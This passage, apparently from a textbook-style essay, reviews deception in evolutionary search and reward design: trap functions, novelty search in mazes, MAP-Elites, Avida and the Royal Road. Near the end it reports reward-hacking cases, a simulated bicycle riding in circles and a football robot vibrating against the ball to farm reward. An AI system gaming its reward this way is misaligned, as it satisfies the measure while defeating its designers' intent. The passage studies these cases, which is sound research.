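Flipping one bit of a string with one or two ones raises the score only if the flip removes a one. A search that flips one bit at a time and accepts improvements therefore moves from these strings to 0000, which differs from the best string, 1111, in every position. A string with three ones is one flip from 1111, but its other three flips also raise the score and lead towards 0000. If the search starts from a random string and picks among improvements at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of finishing at 1111. To improve on 0000, it would have to flip all four bits at once.

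Crossover doesn't help, because the function is just as misleading about parts of the string. Strings that start with 0 score 1.5 on average, compared with 1.125 for those that start with 1. Strings that start with 00 average 2, compared with 1.25 for 11. Goldberg's original definition described this effect, where the pieces that do best on average don't combine into the best whole.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their definition would also cover a plateau. Researchers disagree about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite two papers arguing that its importance may be exaggerated and a third concluding that only problems with some deception are challenging.

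### Dead ends near the exit

Lehman and Stanley tested deception with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot. Its inputs come from six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions and four that show roughly which way the exit lies. The search breeds these networks, and each one has a fixed time to drive the robot from the start to the exit. The ordinary fitness function is

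score = constant − distance from the robot to the exit when time runs out.

Scoring by distance to the exit would work well in an empty room, since any improvement in steering brings the robot closer. But the mazes have dead ends that lead towards the exit and stop at a wall. In the medium maze, a robot has to weave some way along a more difficult path before it outscores a robot in a dead end. In the hard maze, the search can only reach a solution through robots that finish much further from the exit and therefore score much less.

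In typical runs with this score, the robots' final positions clustered in the dead ends. The exit still had the highest score, but the dead ends were local optima. Small improvements in score led the search into them, just as small improvements lead it to 0000 in the trap function.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, leaves the distance to the exit out of the score. A robot scores well if it finishes where few others have finished. For each new robot, the program does the following:

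1. It records a short description of what the robot did. In the maze this is the final position, two numbers.
2. It measures the squared distance from that position to the final positions of the current population and of the robots in an archive.
3. It takes the k nearest of these and averages their distances. The average is the robot's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, it adds the description to the archive permanently.
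5. It breeds from the most novel robots.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to know when to stop.

Suppose a robot's novelty is its mean squared distance to the three nearest earlier robots (k = 3), and the exit is at (11, 13), behind a wall. Three earlier robots finished in a dead end at (10, 10), (10, 11) and (11, 10), and a fourth never left the start at (0, 0). A new robot that finishes in the same dead end, at (11, 11), is 2 units from the exit. Its squared distances to the three nearest robots are 1, 1 and 2, so its novelty is about 1.3. Another new robot finishes at (4, 3), about 12 units from the exit. Its three smallest squared distances are 25, 85 and 98, so its novelty is about 69. The first robot ranks higher when scored by distance to the exit, but the second ranks far higher in novelty search.

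The second robot's advantage fades as more robots finish near (4, 3), because novelty there falls and the search moves on. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places the population has already left. The archive doesn't have to grow without limit. When Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, all 40 runs in the hard maze still succeeded.

Novelty search has far fewer behaviours to explore than there are networks, so it doesn't have to try everything. A great many different networks drive the robot to the same spot, and the walls limit the spots it can reach. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

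They describe novelty as "a proxy for stepping stones", so novelty search still relies on a proxy, but for the intermediate behaviours instead of the goal.

### Results in the mazes and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the ordinary score, with a novelty score and, in the mazes, with random scores. Each maze run tested up to 250,000 robots.

| Task | Ordinary score | Novelty search | Random scores |
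|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 successes, after 56,334 tests on average | 40 successes, after 18,274 tests | 21 successes |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 3 successes | 39 successes, after 35,109 tests | 4 successes |
| Two-legged walker, 50 runs | 2.88 m on average, 6.8 m at best | 4.04 m on average, 13.7 m at best | not tested |

A later passage gives four successes instead of three for the ordinary score in the hard maze. The comparison in the mazes is unusually well controlled because the settings were the same and both scores used only the robot's final position. In the hard maze, scoring robots by distance to the exit worked no better than scoring them at random.

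NEAT already protects variety by making similar networks share their fitness, but the ordinary search still ended up in the dead ends. Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that forcing the rule tables to differ hardly changed the results in the majority task. Robots whose networks have different connections can still drive into the same corner. Novelty search instead rewards differences in what the robots do.

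The walker had two legs and no torso, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. A test lasted 15 seconds but ended early if the walker fell. The ordinary score was the square of the distance travelled. Novelty search described each walker by the position of its centre of mass once a second, so a new way of falling could score as highly as walking. Once the search has tried the simple ways of falling, a walker has to stay up for a while to do something new.

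This seems to have happened in most runs. Novelty search found gaits with a repeating rhythm in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the runs with the ordinary score ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. These short gaits resemble Sims's falling creatures.

The walking result is less clear-cut than the maze results. Distances varied much more between novelty runs, and novelty search used information about the whole walk, while the ordinary score used only the end point. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding this information to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of dropping the goal from the benefit of a richer description of the walk.

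An independent group repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty alone again reached solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness produced more exact ones. Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary search to fine-tune its best results.

### Waypoints along the route

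A designer who knows the way through the maze can reward progress along it. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, placed invisible waypoints on the route, with the exit as the last one, and used the score

score = n + (1 − d),

where n is the number of waypoints the robot has reached and d is its distance to the next one, as a share of the gap between the two. A robot that has reached three waypoints and covered 40% of the distance to the fourth scores 3.4. The second term matters because n alone would leave a plateau between waypoints, like the threshold bonus in the worked example. The exit earns the most points, so it stays the optimum.

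Woolley and Stanley ran each method 30 times in each maze. The table gives the average number of robots tested before one reached the exit.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the exit | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty search | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| A person choosing, with help from novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |

Adding waypoints fixed the distance score, which then worked about as well as novelty search. In the hard maze, the difference between the two was small compared with the variation between runs.

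However, the designer must know the whole route in advance to place the waypoints. They must also be close enough that no dead end lies between one and the next, or the second term becomes deceptive in the same way as the original score. The designer can get all this from the map of a maze, but there is no such map for a walking robot, and Lehman and Stanley point out that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal may be impossible to identify beforehand.

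Knowing the correct route through the maze doesn't tell us which series of networks the search must pass through. Woolley and Stanley give the example of a robot that doubles back on itself before rejoining the right path. It may have got further than its rivals and still be a poor parent, because its way of steering can't take it through the next turn.

### A person choosing the intermediate steps

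A person may recognise a promising robot without being able to write down what makes it promising. In the last method in the table, a user looked at the paths of 12 robots on a screen, picked the interesting ones, and chose whether to breed them for one generation, run a short novelty search from them, or run an ordinary search for the exit. Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each produced five solutions per maze.

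In the hard maze, people made about 32 choices per solution, more than half of them for novelty search. A solution took about seven minutes on average, including the time spent deciding. Novelty search alone took 3.5 times as long.

The users could see the maze, which gave them information the other methods could not use. Woolley and Stanley included the waypoint runs partly to check whether this explained the users' advantage. Those runs had the route built in but still tested 3.6 times as many robots as the users did in the hard maze, so knowing the route doesn't explain the whole advantage. However, the users could also switch between search methods, and nobody tried combining waypoints with novelty search, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the users' judgement.

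Woolley and Stanley also cite Picbreeder as support, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Visitors evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When the researchers used similarity to that skull as the fitness function, none of 20 automated runs reproduced it, although each ran for 30,000 generations. The skull's early ancestors presumably did not look like skulls, so selecting for resemblance would have discarded them.

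The visitors, however, kept whatever looked good without aiming for a skull, which was one of many pictures they produced. The result shows that resemblance to the skull was a poor guide to reaching it, but a person asked to breed the same skull might also have failed.

### Where novelty search does poorly

Novelty search depends on the maze's walls to limit where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, a robot could drive into empty space, where any slight change of direction led to a new final position. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search scored by distance to the exit succeeded in 2 of 100.

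Novelty search can work even when the number of possible descriptions is large. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, each description became 400 numbers long, but novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They also tried a much cruder description, dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. This made little difference until there were 16 squares or fewer. With 16, the search took about three times as long but still found the exit.

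The content of the description matters much more. In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its ordinary fitness, its distance from the exit. Two robots on opposite sides of the exit then count as the same if they are equally far from it. A robot that reaches a new part of the maze can score nothing because another robot finished in a dead end at the same distance. Novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs with this description, compared with 39 when it used the final position.

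The designer therefore still has to choose a proxy. Describing a robot's behaviour by its final position works in a maze because the goal is a position, and a search that spreads over all positions will eventually reach it. When designers don't know which features of a task matter, the description they choose can be as poor a proxy as any fitness function.

Ignoring the score wastes useful information when a task isn't deceptive. *Selecting for Selection* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) used 16-bit strings that earn two points for each 1, which is the Counting Ones exercise with the score doubled. Selection by fitness brought the whole population to the maximum of 32. Selection by novelty averaged 15.8, about the same as random selection, because a typical random string has eight 1s and so scores 16. This version of novelty search was weaker than the full method because it had no archive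 and compared strings directly, but adding an archive would not have provided the missing information that 1s score higher than 0s.

Frans and colleagues also evolved the selection rule, as a small neural network that received each candidate's fitness, novelty and age. On the smooth task, it learned to favour fitter candidates. Across their tasks, the best rules tended to favour novel candidates early and fit ones later.

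Walking was the harder test of novelty search in *Abandoning Objectives*, but novelty search does not always do better on walking tasks. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project inspired by Lehman and Stanley's experiments, the ordinary score beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. This is weak evidence, because the project describes some of its other results as inconsistent, but it suggests that the details of a walking task can affect which method does better.

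### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods use both the score and the behaviour. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as the squares of a maze, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found so far for each cell. At every step it picks a parent at random from the filled cells, makes an altered copy and tests it. The copy goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. Faldor and Cully used this method in Lenia.

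A robot in a far corner of the maze therefore never competes with one in the dead end beside the exit. The robot in the corner can be chosen as a parent, however low its score, until the search finds a better robot for the same square.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that this can make a very large difference. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary algorithm that had the same population size, mutations and starting procedure. In the ordinary algorithm, each new candidate competes with the whole population and replaces the worst member if the candidate is better.

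One problem Qian and colleagues studied is choosing at most k items from a list to form the most valuable set, when each item adds less value the more the set already contains. For example, a new sensor adds less if others already cover the area. They used the number of items as the behaviour, so MAP-Elites kept the best set of each size. MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in expected time polynomial in the problem's size. On some instances, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half of that best possible value.

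In this problem, small sets lead to larger ones, and MAP-Elites keeps them even when larger sets score higher. The proof depends on a behaviour description that suits the problem. Because the instances that the ordinary algorithm fails on are worst cases, the proof doesn't show how often a designer will need MAP-Elites.

### Recent comparisons with ordinary scoring

*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) compares these methods with an ordinary genetic algorithm and with reinforcement learning on two mazes and two tasks that rewarded forward speed. Each method ran 20 times, and the evolutionary methods had a million tests per run. The table gives the median of the best scores. In the mazes, the score is minus the distance to the goal, so 0 means the robot reached it.

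| Task | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning | MAP-Elites | Quality-diversity with a learned description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a maze | −12.1 | not run | 0 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −15.8 | −15.9 | −3.8 | −3.2 |
| Running | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,951 |
| Walking | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 5,115 |

The wheeled robot's task is the fairest comparison of MAP-Elites with ordinary selection, because in the other three tasks Coiffard and colleagues used versions of the quality-diversity methods that choose better mutations with a technique from reinforcement learning. The genetic algorithm didn't have that technique. In the four-legged robot's maze, reinforcement learning alone also got stuck, so the technique can't explain the gain there. In walking, reinforcement learning alone came fairly close to MAP-Elites, so keeping a varied collection may have contributed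 less.

Coiffard and colleagues also measured how much the search depends on the way each robot's behaviour is described. In the wheeled robot's maze, MAP-Elites reached the goal within 200,000 tests when it described each robot by its final position. It needed about 900,000 tests when it used average readings from the robot's laser sensors, and it did not solve the maze when it used the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall.

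The last column of the table shows their method for addressing this problem. A neural network compresses a record of the whole run into a few numbers, which the search uses as the description, so the designer doesn't have to pick the features. In the wheeled robot's maze, the basic version needed 1.5 times as many tests as MAP-Elites and the version in the table needed three times as many, so a designer who knows the right description still saves time by supplying it.

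Keeping a varied collection doesn't guarantee success. In *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several methods ten times on each of six maze tasks. Depending on the task, plain novelty search succeeded in 10% to 80% of runs, MAP-Elites in 0% to 30%, and a more powerful method related to MAP-Elites in 0% to 40%.

The choice of parents is a more likely explanation than deception returning with the score, which is the objection Woolley and Stanley raise against such hybrids. MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from everything it has found, while novelty search concentrates on the robots at the edge of explored territory. The score has little influence in MAP-Elites if the cells are small regions of the maze, because all the robots in a cell are then about equally far from the exit.

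Liu and colleagues' own method runs searches on two related mazes at once, pushing them towards different kinds of network and copying useful finds from one to the other. It succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. The maze tests did not include a search guided by ordinary score. The hopping and walking tests did include one, and a version of the method that rewards both novelty and performance improved fastest on three of the four tasks. That version also shared finds between tasks, so the gain can't all be attributed to novelty.

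Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, argue that a search does not need to measure novelty or variety. They kept the ordinary maze score, which measures progress towards the exit at each time step, but divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 squares and scored each robot separately for its progress within each square. These scores add up to the original one, so the designer adds no new information about the route.

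To choose a parent, the program puts the squares in random order. It keeps only the robots with the best score in the first square, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one is left. This procedure, called lexicase selection, gives a robot that does unusually well in one part of the maze a chance to reproduce even if its total score is low. Sharing credit had much the same effect in the majority task, where it protected rules that solved cases most others got wrong.

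With a single total score, the search never reached the exit. With 4, 16 or 64 scores, it reached the exit faster than MAP-Elites in an experiment with ten runs of each method. Dividing the run into periods of time instead of squares also worked. Unlike using waypoints, using either division doesn't require the designer to know the way through the maze.

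## Two experiments on paying for intermediate steps: digital organisms and the Royal Road

Waypoint rewards worked in the maze, where the designer could read the route off a map. Two other experiments tested intermediate rewards more directly, by running the same search with and without them. In one, self-copying programs reached the goal only when the researchers also rewarded simpler achievements. In the other, strings of ones and zeros reached the goal sooner when the researchers removed some of the bonuses for partial success.

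### Programs that earn running time

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a software system in which short programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each run began with 3,600 copies of one program on a grid. This program was a loop of 50 instructions, chosen from a set of 26. Fifteen of the 50 did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being miscopied, and each new program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The new program replaced whatever was in its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, so programs that copied themselves quickly tended to spread.

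Lehman and colleagues distinguish this kind of competition from a search with an explicit fitness function. But Lenski and colleagues decided what gave a program extra running time, so their table of rewards functioned largely as a fitness function.

A program could earn more time by reading in strings of 32 bits and outputting the correct result of a logic function. All 32 bits had to be right, and each function paid only once in a program's life. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build the other functions from it, and the reward doubled with each extra nand operation a function needs:

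| Function | Fewest nand operations | Running speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR (neither), XOR (A and B differ) | 4 | 16 |
| EQU (A and B are equal) | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply. A program that performs NOT and AND runs 8 times as fast as one of the same length that performs neither, and a program that performs all eight simpler functions runs about a million times as fast. Performing EQU, the goal of the experiment, multiplies the speed by another 32.

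EQU can be built in five operations like this:

1. A nand B gives NAND.
2. A nand the result of step 1 gives "B or not A", which counts as OR_N.
3. B nand the result of step 1 gives "A or not B", also OR_N.
4. The results of steps 2 and 3, combined with nand, give XOR.
5. XOR nand itself gives EQU.

Every intermediate result in this recipe earns its own reward. Evolution did not have to follow the recipe, but the recipe shows how closely the simpler functions are related to the goal.

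### Removing the rewards for simpler functions

Lenski and colleagues ran populations for about 16,000 generations of the starting program under three kinds of reward table:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that were not rewarded for simpler functions tested more different programs, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million. Their programs were shorter and copied themselves sooner. None of the 50 populations evolved EQU, because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which it could have been built. This doesn't prove that rewarding EQU alone never works, since a success rate of up to about 6% could also produce 50 failures. But the difference from the 46% success rate of the populations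 rewarded for simpler functions is far too large to be due to chance.

The middle row covers all 36 combinations that leave out one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population under each combination, so no single reward or pair of rewards was essential. Lenski and colleagues describe the overall rate as only slightly lower than with all the rewards. A gap this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the missing rewards may have made some difference. Ten populations per combination are too few to show which rewards mattered most.

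The sizes of the rewards also helped. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. A program that gains EQU and loses XOR still doubles its speed, because EQU multiplies speed by 32 and XOR by 16. If all nine functions had earned the same reward, that exchange would not have increased the program's speed.

Avida records every program's ancestry, so Lenski and colleagues could look for reused parts. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and found that EQU depended on 35 of the 60. Simpler functions used 22 of those 35, and three were also essential for copying.

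In Avida, the starting program can already copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a system in which copying has to evolve too. Pressure to solve mathematical tasks sped up the shift towards compact self-copying programs, because these could both copy themselves and solve the tasks.

### Steps that lowered fitness

The same closely studied population took 111 steps to reach EQU, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but the one just before EQU removed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had exactly this set of instructions. The next mutation produced EQU and removed AND. Together, the two mutations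 replaced rewards of 2 and 4 with one of 32, so the combined reward rose fourfold.

Lenski and colleagues then reversed the harmful mutation in the program that could perform EQU, and it could no longer do so. In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of these EQU depended on it. A search that changes one instruction at a time and rejects every drop in fitness could not have followed those three routes.

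Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find this less surprising than it may seem. They estimate that useful pairs of mutations, where the first is harmful alone, arise at a rate of about

μ₁ × μ₂ / s,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the rates of the two mutations and s is the share of fitness lost at the first. In Avida, the chance that a given instruction changes into one particular other instruction is 0.0001 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, a particular pair arises about twice in 100 million copies. That is roughly once in a population of 3,600 over 16,000 generations, provided the rest of the program stays suitable throughout. With mutation rates a hundred times lower, the pair would be 10,000 times rarer. Barton and Zuidema therefore doubt that most real organisms could rely on such pairs, though they give some biological examples.

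### Did the designers choose functions that fit together?

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could build on simpler, rewarded ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this. Darwin argued that complex organs develop from simpler structures that were already useful, perhaps for something else. The populations rewarded only for EQU support this answer by showing what happens without such steps. Barton and Zuidema agree that EQU depends on a series of rewarded steps.

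This is a good answer to a question about biology, but the objection still matters to anyone who wants to use intermediate rewards in their own search. All nine functions are built from the same nand instruction, and a short calculation ranks them by difficulty. The designer of a walking robot has no such list. The populations with missing rewards do show, though, that the list doesn't have to be complete. A designer who had overlooked XOR, for instance, would still have had a chance of getting EQU.

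### The Royal Road

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) built a problem that they expected to be ideal for a genetic algorithm. According to Holland's building-block hypothesis, these algorithms find short, useful pieces on different strings and join them by crossover. They therefore divided a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block scored 8 points if all its bits were 1 and 0 points otherwise, so a block with seven 1s scored the same as a block with none.

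They added bonuses for combinations. Blocks 1 and 2 together earned an extra 16 points, as did 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Each complete half of the string earned 32 more, and the whole string another 64. In a second version, they removed the bonuses for pairs and halves:

| Complete blocks | Score with all bonuses | Score without bonuses for pairs and halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 32 | 16 |
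| 1 to 4 | 96 | 32 |
| All eight | 256 | 128 |

The second version turned out to be easier, although Mitchell and colleagues had expected it to be harder because it rewarded fewer intermediate steps. With a population of 128 strings, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 590 generations with all the bonuses and 427 without the ones for pairs and halves. Each average comes from 50 runs, and the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

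The extra bonuses made the first pair too successful. Suppose one string has blocks 1 and 2, and another has only block 8. With the bonuses, the first string scores 32 and the second 8. The first string's descendants quickly take over the population, and block 8 may disappear before crossover can combine it with the pair. The search then has to find block 8 again. In a typical run, Mitchell and colleagues saw the number of strings with some of the other blocks fall sharply, sometimes to zero, as the first pair spread.

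They had already capped a string's expected number of offspring at 1.5 per generation to limit how fast it could spread. Even at that rate, one string can have 128 descendants after about 12 generations, and the average run lasted hundreds of generations.

### Why a simple hill climber did better

A hill climber keeps a single string, changes it slightly and decides whether to keep the change. Mitchell and colleagues tried one in 1992, and as they had expected, it never reached the goal in 50 runs. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest later tested three other hill climbers, using a score that gave 8 points per block and nothing for combinations. They ran each method 200 times, and the table gives the average number of strings it tested before finding the string with 64 ones.

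| Search | Strings tested |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Two hill climbers that accept only improvements | never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | 6,179 |

The random-mutation hill climber flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. It was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues reported similar results for a score that also rewarded combinations.

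Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the winner can cross plateaus because it accepts equal scores. The other two hill climbers reject every flip that doesn't complete a block, so they can only finish blocks that already have seven 1s. From a random start, they succeed only if all eight blocks begin with at least seven 1s, which has probability (9/256)⁸, or about two in a trillion. They restart when they get stuck, but 256,000 tests are far too few to make such a start likely.

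The successful hill climber needs about 301 tests to complete a single block of eight bits on its own. In a string of eight blocks, it wastes more and more flips on blocks that are already complete, and the expected total is about

301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,550,

which is close to the measured average. It never loses a completed block, because any flip inside one lowers the score. The bits in unfinished blocks remain free to change.

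### Hitchhiking

The genetic algorithm was slower partly due to hitchhiking, in which useless bits spread because they are on the same string as a rewarded block. Selection copies whole strings, so a string with block 2 complete also passes on its other 56 bits. The term comes from population genetics, where harmful genes can spread in the same way.

Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* follows one run. The first population contained two copies each of blocks 2, 4 and 8 and none of the other five. Strings with blocks 2 and 4 multiplied rapidly, but they had several 0s where block 3 should have been. Early in the run, a complete block 3 appeared on another string and began to spread, but the offspring of the strings with blocks 2 and 4 crowded it out. Block 3 later appeared again and was lost in the same way.

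Crossover could have replaced the 0s with a good block 3. But block 3 lies between blocks 2 and 4, and a single cut rarely separates bits that are close together. The useless bits next to a successful block are therefore the most likely to hitchhike.

The problem occurred in this run even without bonuses for pairs or halves. Those bonuses made it worse by increasing the advantage of the first string to have a pair.

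To find out how fast a genetic algorithm could be without hitchhiking, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised version. It generates a random string at each step, saves any new block it finds, and immediately combines it with the blocks saved earlier. This takes only about 700 tests on average, because each test tries new values in all eight parts of the string. Nobody could use the method on a real problem, since it has to know in advance which blocks are useful, but it shows how much the real algorithm lost by repeatedly testing the same 0s.

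### Smaller bonuses

Mitchell and colleagues then designed a new score to reduce hitchhiking, using 128-bit strings divided into 16 blocks. A string scored 1.2 if it had at least one complete block, 1.4 if it had a complete pair, 1.6 for a complete group of four, and 1.8 for a complete group of eight. Extra blocks at the same level did not raise the score. Finding the first pair therefore raised the score by a sixth, whereas the original bonuses had raised it from 8 to 32.

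Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and the random-mutation hill climber took about equally long to find a first block. The genetic algorithm was much faster at finding a pair and a group of four, and it found a group of four about twice as often. Neither found a group of eight within a million tests.

These results show that a genetic algorithm can beat the hill climber when combinations earn a bonus, but the small size of the bonuses may not be the reason. The researchers also used a larger population and longer strings and allowed more crossover points, and they did not test large bonuses under the new conditions. They call the results preliminary.

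### What separates the two results

The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because they removed different rewards. Lenski and colleagues compared rewarding all the simpler functions with rewarding none of them. Both of the 1992 Royal Road scores still rewarded single blocks. The Royal Road equivalent of rewarding only EQU would be to reward only the complete string. That string is one of about 18 billion billion, so a search that tests tens of thousands would almost certainly miss it.

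Removing one or two of the eight simpler rewards in Avida is the closest match to removing the Royal Road's bonuses for pairs and halves. In Avida the success rate fell from 46% to 34%, though this may not be a real effect, while on the Royal Road the search got faster. Both experiments suggest that a search needs some reward for early progress, but their results differ on whether adding more rewards helps.

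Reuse of the rewarded parts can't explain the difference. Reuse is complete on the Royal Road, where every rewarded block and combination is part of the final string, but only partial in Avida, where most of the successful populations lost a simpler function when they gained EQU. Reuse makes an intermediate behaviour useful as a step, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger reward for that behaviour will speed up the search.

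The number of ways to reach the goal probably matters more. The 23 successful populations in Avida took 51 to 721 steps to reach EQU. Their first programs to perform it had 49 to 356 instructions, and each of the eight simpler functions was missing from the immediate parent in at least one population. A program can also perform EQU while carrying instructions that EQU doesn't need, which made up 25 of the 60 instructions in the closely studied case. The Royal Road has only one winning string, so the search has to replace every hitchhiking 0.

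Fixing the order of the steps restricts the routes further. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, used a similar score that counted a complete block only if every block to its left was also complete. As in the majority task, progress came in sudden jumps between long plateaus. With eight blocks of eight bits, their algorithm tested about 500,000 strings on average, roughly eight times as many as the genetic algorithm that could complete the blocks in any order. But their algorithm had no crossover, so the fixed order may not account for the whole difference.

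The rewards in Avida were also large enough to reduce the population's variety, but this may have done less damage there. A new program can spread only to neighbouring cells, so it takes longer to displace programs elsewhere on the grid. Avida's programs also reproduce without crossover, so they don't depend on other programs keeping the parts they lack. The Royal Road algorithm relies on crossover, which can't combine two blocks after one of them has disappeared. In the 1992 experiment, the algorithm took 1,022 generations on average without crossover and 590 with it. Lenski and colleagues do not report how the rewards affected variety in Avida, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

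Low variety isn't always harmful, since the hill climber keeps only one string and still beat the genetic algorithm. But the hill climber changes one bit at every test, while mutation in the genetic algorithm changes only about one bit for every three strings, so the genetic algorithm relies on differences between strings to make up for this.

Making every bonus small is also risky. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* criticises Avida's default rewards as unrealistically large, but also notes that populations lose small-effect mutations by chance. Mitchell and Forrest conclude that selection on the Royal Road must be strong enough to preserve the blocks already found, but slow enough that other strings survive to contribute theirs.

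## Learning agents paid for progress: the bicycle, the football robot and the boat race

In Avida and on the Royal Road, a candidate could earn each bonus only once. A reinforcement learning agent collects its reward step by step, so it may be able to go back and earn the same reward many times. A simulated bicycle did this by riding in circles, a football robot by vibrating against the ball, and a racing boat by never finishing the race. A theorem from 1999 shows how to reward progress without creating such loops.

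At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a bicycle's position, speed and lean. It takes an action, such as turning the handlebars, which leads to a new state and a reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest return,

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 100 steps later adds only about 37 to the return. If γ is 1, the return is a plain total, like most of the fitness scores in earlier sections.

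An agent that gets a reward only at the goal faces the same plateau as an evolving population. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress toward the goal.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

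Circling can earn more points than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it gets about 100 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each lap earns about 100 points. After ten laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, it has as many points as it would have earned by reaching the goal, and it can keep going. The rocker in the worked example earned points in both directions, but an agent can exploit this kind of reward even when only one direction earns points.

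Under this simplified reward, riding straight still earns about three times as much per metre as circling. The highest total reward comes from riding nearly all the way and then circling close to the goal, unless reaching the goal brings a very large reward. This misplaced optimum doesn't explain why the real agent circled near the start. Presumably an agent that can barely balance discovers circling long before it can hold a straight course, and then has little reason to change.

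Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. About twenty years later, researchers using newer learning algorithms trained an agent to balance and steer to the goal without any shaping.

### The football robot

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's slides explain, describes a similar problem with a robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training to play football. They rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in football. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The account is brief and second-hand, and it leaves out how the trainers dealt with the problem.

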